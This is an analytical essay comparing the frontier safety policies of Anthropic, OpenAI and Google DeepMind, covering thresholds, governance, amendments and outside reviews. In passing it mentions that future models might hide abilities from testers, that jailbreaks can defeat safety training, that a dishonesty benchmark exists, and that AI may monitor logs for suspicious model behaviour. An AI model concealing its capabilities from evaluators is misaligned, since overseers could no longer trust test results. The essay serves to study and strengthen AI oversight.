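# Whether the Detail of Anthropic's Scaling Policy Makes It Stricter than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's Frameworks

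## The three safety policies and what it means for one to be strict

A frontier safety policy states which abilities would make an AI model severely dangerous, how its developer tests for them, and what the developer will do when a model has one. Examples are the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon and the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies first published these policies voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

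Three of the twelve policies come from the field's leading companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Anthropic's policy came first, and commentators have often called it the most detailed. But the most detailed policy may not be the strictest, because "strict" can refer to several properties, and a policy can have some of them without the others.

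### Three policies on one plan

All three policies have the same if-then structure. The company tests a model and compares the results with a written description of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections, and if it cannot add them, it holds the model back. Some protections, such as filters that block certain answers, stop users from misusing the model. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

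Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy's tiers of protection are called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a model crosses a threshold called CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needs ASL-3 protections. Anthropic must treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is well short of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, make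 the "ultimate determination" and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unilateral pause commitment, but the same two officers still decide under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from July.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. High models need safeguards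 before release, and Critical models also need them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and may accept whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on legal compliance, which calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was coming.

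Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 and has since released three further versions, according to its web page on the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff trace a foreseeable path to severe harm and identify the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow it. They also set "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model reaches a Critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept it before an external release. The governance section does not identify that function. The February 2025 version named three councils,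 among them the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, in a passage quoted by *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three policies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 update, welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section thin.

### Five properties

Specificity is how far two informed readers would agree on whether a rule's condition has been met. Numbers add less specificity than one might expect. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement covers a model that produces a "generational" improvement in one-fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months".

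Anthropic showed more of its arithmetic in version 2.2, which set the AI R&D-5 threshold at two years of average progress in a single year. To estimate average progress, Anthropic multiplied three yearly factors: 4.2 for growth in computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two years of progress is 35², which Anthropic gave as roughly 1,000. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. Replacing it with 2 would put the threshold near 550, and replacing it with 4 would put it near 2,200. I would still call this more specific than OpenAI's wording, since readers can at least see which number they disagree with.

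Stringency is how much a rule demands once its condition is met, and it can vary widely within one document. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to deleting a model's weights if it could not secure them even with interim measures. For cyberattacks, it committed only to consulting experts, running tests and considering limits on access.

A rule leaves a company discretion if the company can decide whether the rule applies, or accept the risk anyway. OpenAI's framework explicitly gives its leadership this power. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each Critical Capability Level, but a model may also go ahead if the company "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what rivals apply to similar models. Google DeepMind warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

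Strictness also depends on how easily a company can amend its policy. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP, and the company logs them publicly. Changes have not been rare, though. Version 3.4 was the ninth in under three years. The notice period has also shrunk slightly. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, while version 3.4 allows it to publish the change the day it takes effect.

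The last property is what happens after a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to investigate reports from staff and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". None of the three policies sets a penalty for the company, so any serious consequence has to come from the law, the press, customers or employees who leave.

A policy's binding force is how difficult and damaging it would be for the company to waive, rewrite or break a rule. It depends on how much discretion the company has, how easily it can amend the policy and what the consequences of a breach are. A policy can be specific and stringent but have very little binding force.

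### Two invented rules

Suppose a company writes: "If a model answers more than 60 of these 100 virology questions correctly, we will not release it until an outside laboratory has tried and failed to break its safeguards. The chief executive may waive this requirement." The rule is demanding, and anyone with the answer sheet can tell whether it applies. But the chief executive can sign a waiver just before a launch and release the model anyway.

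Suppose another company writes: "We will never release a model that is too dangerous for the public. Nobody in this company may lift the ban." Informed people could argue for months over what "too dangerous" means. But once they agree that a model is too dangerous, the company cannot release it without breaking the policy.

Which company is stricter depends on who interprets the ban. If an outside panel decides what counts as too dangerous, the vague ban can stop a launch that the virology rule would allow. If the chief executive decides, the ban stops only the models that the chief executive already wanted to stop. The power to interpret a rule can have the same effect as the power to waive it, but its use is harder to notice, because waiving the virology rule at least leaves a score of 61 and a signed waiver for somebody to find.

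### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over when to write exact laws and when to write vague ones. The usual source is *Rules Versus Standards*, a 1992 paper by Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard. It distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody gives the law its content. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, gets its content in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what was excessive. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to decide the answer beforehand. Standards take more work to apply because each driver has to guess what a court would decide, and each court has to work it out again. Rules therefore work better where the same situation comes up often, and standards where cases are rare and unlike one another.

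Dangerous new abilities in AI models are rare and unlike one another, so by Kaplow's reasoning a developer has a reasonable case for using standards rather than rules. Anthropic reached a similar position from experience. Version 3.4 of its policy calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

Kaplow also treated a law's complexity as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, a distinction that matters for Anthropic's reputation for detail. The ASL-3 standard for deployment in version 2.2 has seven criteria and fills most of a page. Under the first, the company must "make a compelling case" that it has mapped the ways an attacker could misuse the model. Another requires red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but Anthropic declines in a footnote to set the number of hours, the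 testers' level of access or the pass mark. The criteria describe in detail what the company will consider, but people still have to judge afterwards whether the case is compelling.

Even a genuine rule may restrain its author very little. A speed limit constrains police officers and judges because a legislature set the number and they can't change it, and drivers have no say in how courts interpret it. In a company's safety policy, mostly the same people write the rules, follow them and interpret them.

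| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Interprets the text | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model | Nobody named |
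| Handles changes | Board approves, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive or a designee decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them |
| Can check the decision | Board and Trust must approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks rivals already pose | Board may reverse it | Unspecified escalation procedures |

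OpenAI had to interpret its own framework in August 2026. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework has no automatic halt for a model that might have reached the threshold; the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to test further. OpenAI itself chose how much work to stop. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements and let other work continue. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI had stopped two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold.

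Amending a policy can have the same effect as interpreting it. If a company can replace an inconvenient number, the number binds it only until the replacement takes effect. The remaining protection depends on how hard it is to get the change approved and how bad the change looks.

### Two hypotheses about detail

One hypothesis is that a detailed policy constrains a company more because breaches are easier to see. Employees, journalists and regulators can check an exact promise, and a company that publicly breaks one loses trust. Detail may also help inside the company, where a team that needs money or time for security can point to a written requirement. Anthropic has claimed this benefit, saying the RSP has served as a "forcing function" for safety work.

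A small piece of evidence for this comes from the RSP's first year. The original policy called for tests every three months. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest tests had come three days late. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a safety margin that the policy specified. If Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly", it would have had no missed date to report.

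The rival hypothesis is that a detailed policy still leaves the judgment to the company and only describes it at greater length. The same log entry also supports this hypothesis. In the update that disclosed the late tests, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six, replaced the fixed safety margin with informal forecasts, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies. It said the shorter interval had rushed its testers and made the tests worse. That may well be true, and a conscientious company would amend a bad rule. But the company that missed the deadline also sets the next one, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether it changed the rule to fix a flaw or for its own convenience. A company may even be more likely to amend an exact rule, because others can easily catch it breaking one.

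A three-day delay is too small to settle much. Better evidence would come from a case where the written rule required something expensive that the company did not want to do. Compliance would support the view that detailed rules constrain a company, but it would count against that view if the company interpreted the rule in a way that let it go ahead, or changed the text first. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted the same way in a similar position, under texts of different precision, the precision probably made little difference.

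The answer may also differ between parts of a policy. Dates, reports and required signatures are easy to check, while a finding that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to check. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it commissions an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept to the RSP. The review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

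## Anthropic's first policy measured against UK government guidance

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was an early outside standard for frontier safety policies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it on 27 October 2023, a few days before Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It covers nine areas, from protecting model weights to labeling AI-generated material. One area is "responsible capability scaling", which means testing models as they become more capable and deciding in advance what to do about the results. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind five weeks before the guidance came out.

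Under that heading the government listed seven broad practices. A developer should assess risks throughout a model's life, set risk thresholds in advance, commit to protections at each threshold and adapt those protections to how it deploys the model. It should also prepare to pause, share its assessments with governments and other developers, and accept internal and external checks. Each practice contains more specific recommendations, and researchers later counted 27 in total.

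One of the 27, which is close to a definition of specificity, is that a threshold should rest on testable observations, chosen so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. The government doubted that anyone could do this completely. It thought the science of evaluation was too young for predefined tests to catch every risk reliably, and it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings from exploratory testing.

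The guidance had no legal force, so a company that skipped a practice risked little more than a poor review. The UK government called the guidance a "potential menu" and told readers not to treat it as policy that companies had to enact.

According to the UK government press notice *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the Technology Secretary had asked companies in September to publish their safety policies. Six did so on the day the guidance came out. In its reply on capability scaling, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea and said it hoped every frontier developer would adopt such a policy. It described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its Responsible Scaling Policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also conceded that AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) was "not yet defined" because systems at that level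 were too far off.

Anthropic was likely to do well against the UK guidance, because the government had gathered practices that some developers already followed, and Anthropic had drawn on British, European and American policy proposals when it wrote version 1.0. The guidance and the policy both contain thresholds, protections tied to them and plans for a pause. A high mark would therefore show that Anthropic had written down what experts recommended at the time, but it would be much weaker evidence that those recommendations could restrain a company.

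### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Within days, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, published a review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers compared the six companies' replies with all 42 practices in the nine areas. Using their own judgment, they gave each reply two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it did not meet, for a maximum score of 84.

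Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, but it was the only company that had published a policy on it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's.

Anthropic scored about 69 points and OpenAI about 62. The seven practices on capability scaling were worth 14 points in total, so the missing documents could account for Anthropic's entire lead. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies by May 2024, which made this part of the ranking obsolete.

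The reviewers were also grading what companies wrote rather than what they did. Anthropic lost points mainly on training data, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the company had misread the question, thinking the government was asking only about data from users.

### Choosing the essential practices

In March 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a closer study, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). It compared Anthropic's policy with the 27 recommendations on capability scaling, leaving aside the other eight areas, and gave no scores. Four researchers each picked six recommendations that they thought essential, meaning that any policy without them would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. After discussing their differences, they kept the eight that at least two of them supported. They combined two of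 these because both concerned risk thresholds, which left seven practices.

The study examined only Anthropic's policy, so it cannot be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's framework had been public for about three months, but the researchers chose Anthropic's because it was the original. They found its thresholds vague but did not assess whether OpenAI's were clearer.

The choice of practices mattered too. The list of seven left out the government's recommendation to guard against "overshooting", where a model passes a dangerous threshold before anyone notices. Anthropic's plan for this was one of the most exact parts of version 1.0. It planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a combined measure of growth in computing power and improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to trigger with a sixfold margin, so a model that fell just short of triggering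 one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised two of the practices they chose to examine: Anthropic's commitment to put protections in place before going ahead and its planning for a pause. They found the policy weak on telling governments about dangerous models, outside verification and thresholds that an outsider could check. Their main recommendation concerned the thresholds.

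### A trigger at "the primary source of risk"

Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic offered only an "early guess" for ASL-4, which was that AI would have become the primary source of national security risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that experts could easily disagree about whether a model fitted either description.

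They then worked out what the ASL-4 wording might mean in numbers. If AI is the main source of a risk, it must contribute at least as much as everything else combined. For the non-AI risk, they cited an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people is over 1 in 100 each year. On that reading, AI would have to add roughly another 1 in 100 before a model counted as ASL-4, doubling the total.

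Other industries tolerate far less risk. The researchers drew on a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. The loosest limit was 1 in 10,000 a year, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive set in 1991 and later made ten times stricter. The strictest was a Czech limit of 1 in 10 billion for hazardous facilities, which may be too low for many of them to meet. Anthropic's implied trigger, a yearly chance of about 1 in 100, was about 100 times higher than the loosest limit. Over a century, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 1% at the loosest limit.

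Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 trigger within the range of the industrial limits, and the ASL-3 trigger 100 times lower. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4, ASL-3 would begin at 1 in a million. The tolerated probability would fall in proportion to the death toll, so a disaster that killed 10,000 people would have to be ten times less likely than one that killed 1,000.

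The comparison makes Anthropic look more reckless than it was. An industrial limit normally applies to a plant with its valves, alarms and containment working, whereas the ASL-4 trigger applied to a model without added protections, and crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to add more. A model just below the trigger would still have had ASL-3 protections. If its risk without them was 1 in 100, and they stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10,000, the same as the loosest industrial limit. If they stopped only half, it would be 1 in 200. The remaining risk therefore depended heavily on how well the protections worked, and version 1.0 set no numerical limit on it.

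### Relative and absolute thresholds

The ASL-4 guess was a relative threshold, because it compared the risk from AI with the risk from other sources. An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of added risk, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, however large the other risks are. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted companies to use only absolute thresholds.

They argued in part that the baseline can move. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 1 in 10 a year, AI would have to add another 1 in 10 before the threshold applied. A model could also cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous if better defenses cut the non-AI risk far enough. The researchers also worried that, because estimates of the baseline vary widely, an unscrupulous company could pick a high one and report that its model fell short of the threshold.

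Anthropic deliberately accepted a moving baseline. It expected that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved, which is reasonable if the model has become less useful to an attacker. It also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, which prevented each developer from citing its rivals' dangerous models as a reason to release its own.

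An absolute threshold still depends partly on a baseline. The researchers would count only catastrophes that could not have happened without AI, so someone has to estimate what an attacker could have done with only textbooks and a search engine. They also applied the limit to a single model, so if 20 models from different companies each stayed just under 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly risk could approach 1 in 500 with every company in compliance. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but no company could tell from its own tests whether the limit had been met.

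Anthropic has since fixed the baseline for one threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches that threshold if it can replace a scarce expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests reading "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that later models don't raise the baseline. But Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' models already pose, although it must also report its own remaining risk in absolute terms. Version 3.4 sets no limit on that remaining risk.

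### Measuring a risk of 1 in 10,000

The proposal depends on estimating such small probabilities, which Anderson-Samways and colleagues conceded can be hard. If a kind of accident has not happened in *n* years, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that its yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 accident-free years, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million. Engineers need less time because they pool the records of many similar plants and combine the known failure rates of parts. A newly released model has no such record, and terrorist attempts do not fail at a steady rate as mechanical parts do.

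A developer would have to estimate the risk by multiplying guesses. In an invented example, one analyst expects five serious attempts a year to use the model and gives each a 1-in-500 chance of succeeding because of it. The yearly risk is then 5 × 1/500, or 1 in 100. Another analyst expects one attempt every two years, with a 1-in-5,000 chance of success, which gives 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The analysts differ by a factor of ten on each guess, which is plausible for events that have almost never happened. Their results therefore differ by a factor of 100, enough to cover the whole distance between the estimated bioweapons baseline and the loosest industrial limit.

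Anthropic had trouble with a simpler quantity, the sixfold safety margin in version 1.0, which concerned only how a model's abilities grow with scale. In October 2024, it said its techniques could not predict this margin with confidence. The headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, state conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

A threshold set as a test score is easier to check than one set as a probability. For Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic set one ASL-3 threshold at passing half of a list of autonomous tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded at least one time in ten. Any observer with the results could see whether a model had crossed the threshold. But as Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out, it is difficult to say how much danger to society that score represents. A probability threshold expresses the danger directly, but two informed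 observers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it, so it would fail the UK government's test of agreement.

Writing the probabilities down would still have some value, because each analyst would have to show how many attacks they expected and how many they thought would succeed. The researchers also wanted qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers, and a government body or an industry association to standardize the method. Standardization is probably the part of the proposal that matters most for binding companies, because a company that chooses its own method can also choose the guesses that go into it.

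### The seven practices under the current policy

Both reviews covered version 1.0. The current version, 3.4, is weaker on the two practices for which Anthropic received the most credit in the 2024 study, but stronger on outside verification.

| Practice | Version 1.0, according to Anderson-Samways and colleagues | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good, though tests may understate abilities | Largely met |
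| Monitor models in development and after release | Decent in training, limited after release | Largely met |
| Set thresholds that observers can check | Too vague | Not met |
| Go ahead only with protections in place | Strong | Met in limited cases |
| Tell governments when a model crosses a threshold | Almost absent | Not met |
| Prepare to pause | Strong | Not met |
| Let outsiders verify | Too little and too late | Partly met |

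On risk assessment, the researchers liked Anthropic's combination of tests and forecasts but worried that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They cited a finding that offering a model a $300,000 tip for a better answer improved its performance, and they warned that future models might hide abilities from their testers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the threats, test results, protections and remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. This is more than version 1.0 required. But Anthropic no longer promises to test at fixed increases in effective compute or to forecast a model's abilities before each training run. Its four capability thresholds also leave out cyberattacks, which version 1.0 named as a source of catastrophic risk.

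Monitoring has also improved. The researchers found little monitoring of released models in version 1.0 beyond automated misuse detection, and they recommended adding human staff, for example in a round-the-clock security center. This was a little harsh, since Anthropic had also promised a channel for reporting flaws and prompt repairs to dangerous ones. Anthropic now commits to maintaining filters, bug bounties and threat intelligence. Inside the company, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by employees or models. Much of this is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". It has met at least some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters,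 nearly three months early.

Thresholds remain the weak point, as Anthropic largely acknowledges. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests that will show whether a model has crossed one. The most exact threshold concerns automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed and for it to be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

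Outsiders have found it difficult too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But even with extensive non-public data, METR could say only that it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has retreated furthest on its commitment to go ahead only with protections in place. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had praised it for committing to results as well as procedures. Under version 1.0, for example, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only after expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological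 weapons. Its fuller standards are now recommendations to the whole industry, and it does not commit to following them if other developers don't. It promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic added a commitment to notify the US government about more dangerous models, then later dropped it. In version 1.0, the researchers found only one passage on informing governments, which was about consulting officials before loosening the policy in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. They overlooked a promise to work with law enforcement or national security authorities on the most serious cases of misuse, but that promise concerned what customers did with a model, so it did not fill the gap. By version 2.2, Anthropic had committed to notifying a US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, which is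 roughly what the study had asked for. Version 3.4 contains no such commitment. Officials can read in a public Risk Report whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, but they may have to wait months for the report, and they get the same redacted copy as everyone else.

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause in training, and to keep supplying its partners with existing models during it. The researchers valued this because a company that has not prepared for the cost of a pause has more reason to avoid one. They also suggested writing the possibility of an emergency pause into customer contracts. Version 2.2 included exercises for pausing training. Version 3.4 requires neither the financial planning nor the exercises, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy does not oblige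 it to.

Anthropic has come closer to taking the study's advice on verification than on any other subject. Version 1.0 called for external audits only at ASL-4. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted them from ASL-3 onward, with outsiders checking the results of individual tests as well as the methods. They used aviation as their model, because manufacturers inspect their suppliers and public authorities inspect the manufacturers. Their example was the Alaska Airlines jet that lost a panel after those inspections had failed, which also shows that audits can miss problems.

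Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. The reviewers see an almost complete text, must not have a financial stake in Anthropic and are asked to publish their findings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review in other cases. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In November 2026 it announced that it had met the threshold based on models it expected to build, according to a company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The rule refers to models that a report already covers, so it is unclear whether that announcement makes an outside review compulsory.

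## METR's review of what the policies have in common

Both reviews of version 1.0 came out before Google DeepMind had published a policy, so neither could compare the three companies' documents. METR compared them in August 2024, in the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The review quotes the companies at length on the same subjects without scoring their policies, so readers can see where one company gave a number and another wrote "appropriate", and how the wording changed between editions.

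### METR and the companies it reviews

METR studies advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. A few months earlier, it had been consulting with several parties on the idea of a responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, lists five things a good policy should cover: which "specific observations" would show that further scaling was unsafe, which protections the company relies on, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can verify that it keeps its commitments. METR hoped that third parties would then compare, criticize and stress-test the policies.

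METR helped to invent the kind of document it is reviewing. It ran pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, five of the twelve companies covered in the latest edition of its review. It also offers support to developers working on a policy. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models.

These relationships may affect what METR is willing to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a separate pilot assessment, disclosed that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. In that pilot, METR also tried not to invite "salient comparisons" between companies. *Common Elements* does not disclose similar restraint, but METR has an obvious reason to describe policies instead of ranking them. The quotations are still reliable evidence, since anyone can check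 them against the originals.

### From three policies to twelve

For the first edition, METR read the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified eight themes they shared. It updated the text that November, after Anthropic had rewritten its policy. By March 2025 nine more companies had published policies: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR checked the new policies for the same themes and split halting into separate elements for deployment and development, which brought the number of elements to nine. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies, uses newer versions of their policies where available, and adds relevant passages from European and Californian rules. METR's *Updates* page listed no later edition as of late November 2026.

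The first five elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The other four are how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities, how often they test, who holds the company to account, and how the company updates its policy. METR briefly explains why each element matters, then quotes the policies that include it. A table at the front shows which policies contain which elements.

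In the December table, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine (up from eight in March), conditions for halting development in eight (up from seven) and some form of accountability in all twelve (up from ten).

METR credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with all nine elements. This was almost inevitable, because METR had derived the elements from those three companies' policies. Although the table shows that Cohere's policy has no conditions for halting anything, it can't distinguish the three leading companies from one another.

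A policy also needs to say very little for METR to include it in the table. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, says it must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. Nvidia refers in passing to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counts both as conditions for halting development. It had not counted Nvidia's in March, although METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists no revision of Nvidia's policy. METR probably read the same sentence more generously the second time. Informed readers can apparently disagree even about whether a policy contains an element, which is an easier question than whether a model has met the policy's conditions.

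xAI's entry is a good example of an exact rule that demands little. One of its conditions for release is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the score can apply this rule, which makes it more specific than almost anything in Anthropic's policy. But a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would pass.

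### When a company must test again

In August 2024, all three companies had numerical triggers for a new round of tests. By December 2025, only Anthropic still had them, according to the passages METR quotes in the two editions.

| | Quoted in August 2024 | Quoted in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
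| OpenAI | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address |
| Google DeepMind | Aims for every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | First external release of a new frontier model, then later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |

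In 2024, OpenAI required more frequent testing than Anthropic as effective compute grew. A hundredfold increase would have triggered about six rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's, not counting tests required at fixed time intervals. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had the most specific testing schedule, mainly because the other two companies had dropped theirs.

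An outsider would also have found the fourfold trigger hard to check, because effective compute counts better methods as well as computing power. Suppose a company uses no more computing power than before, but better methods give it a model that would have needed eight times as much under the old ones. The model's effective compute has still grown eightfold. Only the company has the data to work this out. The six-month limit is much easier to verify. Anthropic explained in version 2.2 that it chose a time limit because it had no better way to measure improvements made after the main training run.

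OpenAI's "plausible chance" is easier to disagree about than a fourfold increase. However, OpenAI adds examples that its staff could easily recognize, including every frontier model it plans to release and major changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Agents the company uses only internally also count if they substantially advance the state of the art. Google DeepMind is equally clear about the first release of a new model, but for later versions its staff have to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "material".

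A fixed trigger can also be less cautious than a vague one. Under version 2.2, a model trained four months after its predecessor with three times the effective compute did not need a comprehensive assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for one. That was safe only if the earlier model was so far below the threshold that a threefold increase would not matter, and Anthropic had already admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence. OpenAI's wording would cover the new model as soon as someone there thought it could plausibly cross a threshold. That rule was easier to evade than Anthropic's, but it could catch more cases if OpenAI applied it conscientiously.

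### How hard testers must try

A model with dangerous abilities can still do badly on a test of them if it refuses to answer or if the testers have not given it the right tools. An attacker might later get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training. Fine-tuning can also improve a model's performance, as can scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR warns that a company can significantly underestimate a model's abilities unless it makes a dedicated effort, called elicitation, to bring them out fully.

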